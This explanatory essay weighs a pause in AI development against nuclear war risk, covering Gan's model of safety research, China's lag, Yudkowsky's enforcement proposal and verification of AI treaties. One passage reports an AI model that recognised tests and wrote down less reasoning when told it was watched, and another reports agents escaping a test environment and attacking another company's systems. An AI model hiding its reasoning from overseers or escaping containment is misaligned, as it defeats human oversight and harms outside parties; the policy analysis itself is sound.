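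Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. If development continues at full speed, it ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Without any safety research, simply operating the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Gan assumes that a company devoting all its computing power to safety could halve the danger every 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17 months.

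That fits within the 30 months available (the original 18 plus the 12 that the rival allows). But if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, even 30 months spent on nothing else would be too short, and no rule could satisfy both promises.

Gan also describes a policy that would work if productivity were at least 69 percent of his assumed value. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so work that would have taken half of its chips takes only an eighth, leaving the rest for safety research. For productivity between 57 and 69 percent, the model doesn't show whether any policy would succeed.

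At the 69 percent level, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI over five years. They get nothing for the first 30 months, and a company would be very unlikely to survive this without public money. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version with 7.5 months of initial research also leaves an 8 percent risk and reduces five-year value by only 4.1 percent.

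Delaying AI for 12 months, the maximum, adds up to a 0.24 percent chance of a large nuclear war, or about a 0.005 percent chance of permanent ruin. Gan's model omits this nuclear risk. Both figures are far smaller than the 67-percentage-point fall in AI risk.

The 75 percent and most of the other inputs are judgements, so Gan reran the scenario with risks from full-speed development of 25, 10 and 5 percent, tightening the ceiling in proportion. The required productivity stayed the same. If the remaining danger also shrinks in proportion, the policy would cut a 5 percent risk to about 0.3 percent. That reduction of 4.7 percentage points would still be almost 20 times the increase in nuclear risk, even if every large nuclear war were irreversible.

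The ceiling limits risk less than it seems to. It allows each of three companies about a 1.6 percent chance of catastrophe a month, and if all three stayed at that limit for 30 months, the total chance would be 77 percent. The 8 percent figure comes from the particular policy, whose risk stays far below the ceiling most of the time. Even the AI Futures Project calls a limit of 1 percent a month "enormously high", and contrasts it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

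### What a year of safety research is worth

In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level of effort removes about 64 percent of all later danger. This assumed productivity is very optimistic compared with the timing rule, which used falls in AI risk of 10 percent and 1 percent a year. The table converts between the two measures.

| Danger removed by a year of research at the usual effort | Share of Gan's assumed productivity | What follows in his scenario |
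|---|---|---|
| 64% | 100% | A year's pause at the start cuts the risk from 75% to 40% |
| 51% | 69% | A year of pure safety research, then development with all spare computing power going to safety, keeps both promises |
| 45% | 57% | Below this, no rule can keep both promises |
| 10% | 10% | A year's pause cuts a 75% risk to about 72% |
| 1% | 1% | A year's pause achieves almost nothing |

A pause is the better choice even in the fourth row, because three percentage points far outweigh a year of nuclear risk. Nuclear war could decide the matter only in the last row, and only for someone who expects most large nuclear wars to be irreversible.

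Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because Gan's 64 percent is based on the AI Futures Project's guess about what regulation could achieve. His policy also depends on lessons from today's AI systems still applying to the final ones. If half of those lessons stopped applying, the policy would require research to be more productive than he assumes.

Amodei and Lifland disagree more about how much a short slowdown would help than about the dangers of racing. Amodei thinks a year or two would make a great difference because there is so much to learn from current models. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping with the research. If he is right, a pause by one country can only be a beginning, and the relevant nuclear risk is closer to the 2.4 percent for ten years.

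A recent pause at OpenAI gives some evidence of what slowing AI would gain, though it lasted a few weeks, not years. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the company paused its largest training run after finding that one of its Astra models was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. But around half the time, the model could tell that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause revealed a problem with the tests but was too short to solve it.

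In another case, OpenAI decided on 28 September 2026 to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This shows that a company will sometimes act on such warnings. It is weaker evidence that extra time makes AI safer, because OpenAI continued development and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

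Holding back a release also does not reduce dangers inside the company. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that roughly 95 percent of the agents were running an internal research model. A rule about public releases would not have covered that model, but a limit on training or internal use might have.

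Some researchers doubt that slowing AI would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues worry that governments would regulate badly, for instance by handing power to a few companies. They recommend improving transparency and verification now, and slowing the riskiest research only if automated AI research crosses an agreed danger threshold. These preparations add almost no nuclear risk, because they don't delay AI development.

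### How long one country can wait

The 12-month deadline in Gan's model comes from the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. The Project thinks China would take longer than that to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports this with a separate estimate that China is six to seven months behind the United States, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and benefit from leaked ideas. They would lose some of that help if American companies slowed down, so a slowdown would probably shrink the American lead without ending it.

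This weakens the claim that any American delay hands victory to China, but it doesn't justify one country pausing for several years. The United States would have to resume, or reach an agreement, after about a year, so the nuclear risk from pausing alone is limited to about 0.24 percent.

A pause might also change the yearly risk of nuclear war, which the table holds fixed. If China believed the pause was real, it would have less reason to attack before a decisive American AI was ready. But China would be hard to convince. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run or will see the day the run begins. If outsiders can't check a delay a company has publicly announced, a rival government has little reason to trust one inside a secret military programme.

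### When enforcing a ban could start a war

In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine that the six-month pause proposed by the Future of Life Institute was far too weak. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs, track the sale of advanced chips and extend the limits to every country. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike. He also thought nuclear-armed allies should openly accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs, because human extinction would be worse than a nuclear war.

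He wanted an international agreement that states would uphold by force if necessary. Some readers took this as a call for one country to bomb data centres on its own authority, or even to use nuclear weapons, but he proposed neither. The proposal is still frightening, because enforcing it could mean attacking a country that might have nuclear weapons and might retaliate with them.

Defenders of bombing data centres compared the idea with existing controls on nuclear and biological weapons. They argued that governments have long considered airstrikes on nuclear enrichment plants, even though one more nuclear-armed state would be much less dangerous to humanity than a hostile superintelligence. Critics replied that countries seldom go to war over broken arms treaties, and that bombing another state's data centres would be an extraordinary violation of its sovereignty.

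The comparison with enrichment plants is also limited because the countries best able to build a superintelligence, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. If the United States and China both joined a ban, most violators would be weaker states, and the two powers could usually stop them by cutting off their supply of chips. If one of the two stayed out, enforcing the ban against it could mean attacking a nuclear power.

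Suppose a ten-year ban leads to one airstrike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, and the strike has a 5 percent chance of starting a large nuclear war. This risk alone is about twice the 2.4 percent from waiting ten years. Suppose also that the strike delays a dangerous project by one year, and that safety research in that year lowers the chance of human extinction from 10 to 9 percent.

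For someone who counts only permanent ruin, the strike is worthwhile. If it has a 5 percent chance of starting a large war, and one such war in 50 is irreversible, it adds 0.1 percentage points of existential risk and removes one point. This is why Yudkowsky's ranking doesn't depend on his near-certainty that AI would kill everyone, and why some people with much lower estimates have defended it. For someone who counts the lives of people now alive, the strike is not worthwhile. Removing one point of extinction risk saves about 82 million lives on average. But if the war would kill 2.5 billion people, about the toll of the second-largest war modelled by Xia and colleagues, a 5 percent chance of it means 125 million deaths on average.

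These numbers are invented, but they show that enforcing a ban could do more harm than the delay. They may also make the strike look better than it is, because a nuclear war would not solve the AI problem. One critic of Yudkowsky's proposal objected that people were treating such a war as a reset button. Survivors would find it harder to cooperate, and they might despise the idea of AI alignment if the war had begun over it. A surviving state could then build the same dangerous system with fewer safeguards. The chance that a war over AI would ruin humanity's prospects may therefore be well above one in 50.

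### What governments could negotiate instead

An agreement avoids most of this danger if the main nuclear powers join willingly and can check one another's compliance. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and governance tools, which they said did not yet exist.

Cold War treaties are only a partial guide to limiting AI. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 test-ban treaty covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not those underground. Later treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre looks the same whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions. Inspectors would probably need access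 to the building or to monitoring devices on the chips. A limit on computing power is easier to check than a limit on how fast AI improves, though better algorithms would weaken it over time.

A long agreement to slow AI could also create a danger if it collapsed, because countries might have accumulated huge numbers of idle chips. The AI Futures Project warns that AI could then progress extremely fast. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to make such a race less likely. Like mutually assured destruction with nuclear weapons, this would require rivals to believe one another's threats.

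In November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a gentler approach, a "Manchester Compact" to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. As described, it would not limit the speed of development, so it would add almost nothing to nuclear risk but would gain no time by itself. It could still make a later slowdown easier, since countries that already reported incidents and accepted independent checks would have fewer new arrangements to set up.

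Amodei's September essay described a longer series of steps for talks with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, including a limit on how fast AI improves itself, and ending with a full pause. Governments could stop at any step, and failure at a later step need not undo the earlier ones. The early steps are the easiest to agree on because no country has to give up its place in the AI race.

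Neither government has shown much interest in the higher steps. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and that Beijing called the American companies' appeals "fearmongering". Still, Trump and Xi have agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, and at their meeting in Shenzhen they promised to discuss nuclear risks. Officials could use the two sets of talks to keep a dispute over a data centre from becoming a military crisis.

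Lifland would pause American AI research first, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China refused and kept racing, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. The failed attempt would have added at most about a year of exposure to nuclear risk, and any safety research done in that year would still be useful.
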